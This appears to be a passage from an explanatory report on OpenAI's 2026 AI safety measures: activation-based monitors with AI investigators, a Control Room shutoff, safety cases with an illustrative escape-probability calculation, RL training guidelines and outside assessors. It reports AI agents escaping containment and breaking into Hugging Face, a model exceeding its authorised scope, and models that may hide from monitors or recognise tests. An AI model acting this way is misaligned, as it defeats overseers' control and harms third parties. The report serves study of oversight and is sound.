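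OpenAI seems to have based its decisions on what models did or could do. An attack led to the July stoppage, and an agent's escape led to the September one. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back but does not describe the evidence in detail. Altman said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Readings of the models' inner workings may have contributed to that judgement, but OpenAI has not published a case in which they determined its decision.

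They do play a part in OpenAI's new monitoring. Detectors similar to the probes in the third section check a model's activations at every token, then pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that examine the model's reasoning and actions. The whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the September escape, but does not specify which layer flagged it.

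OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and a different kind of attack might be harder to detect.

A detector can show that something looks wrong without showing why. OpenAI has a sensible rule that staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. After the September alert, the run continued for more than two hours. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

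### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers use them in industries such as nuclear power. A safety case divides a broad claim about safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

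The proposed documents would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of trying to escape during a run, that 1% of attempts get past the containment and that monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If these chances are independent, the probability of an undetected escape is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. But a model that can defeat the containment may also be unusually good at hiding from the monitor. If monitoring misses half of the escapes by such models, the probability rises to 1 in 2,000. People who understood how the model makes and hides its plans could judge how closely the two abilities go together. Without that knowledge, they have to estimate it from tests, with all the limits of a test record.

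The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop training if the rate passed a set threshold. They would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training would not teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Both measures protect evidence about the model without requiring an explanation of how it works.

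OpenAI's procedure is meant to expose weak arguments. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. But they all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops.

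Understanding matters most after a model has seriously misbehaved, and the guidelines ask researchers to look for the root cause with experiments on the training process. In an ablation, they remove a suspected cause, such as a faulty reward, and see whether the behaviour still develops. They also rerun the model from the same point to see how often it behaves the same way. OpenAI could learn from such experiments what to change in training, even if nobody could find the tendency to misbehave in the model's weights.

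On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work will complement its safety cases. The assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. One of the four, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

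Another, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will assess whether training encouraged this, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. It may be hardest to show that people could detect this reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI found that model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.
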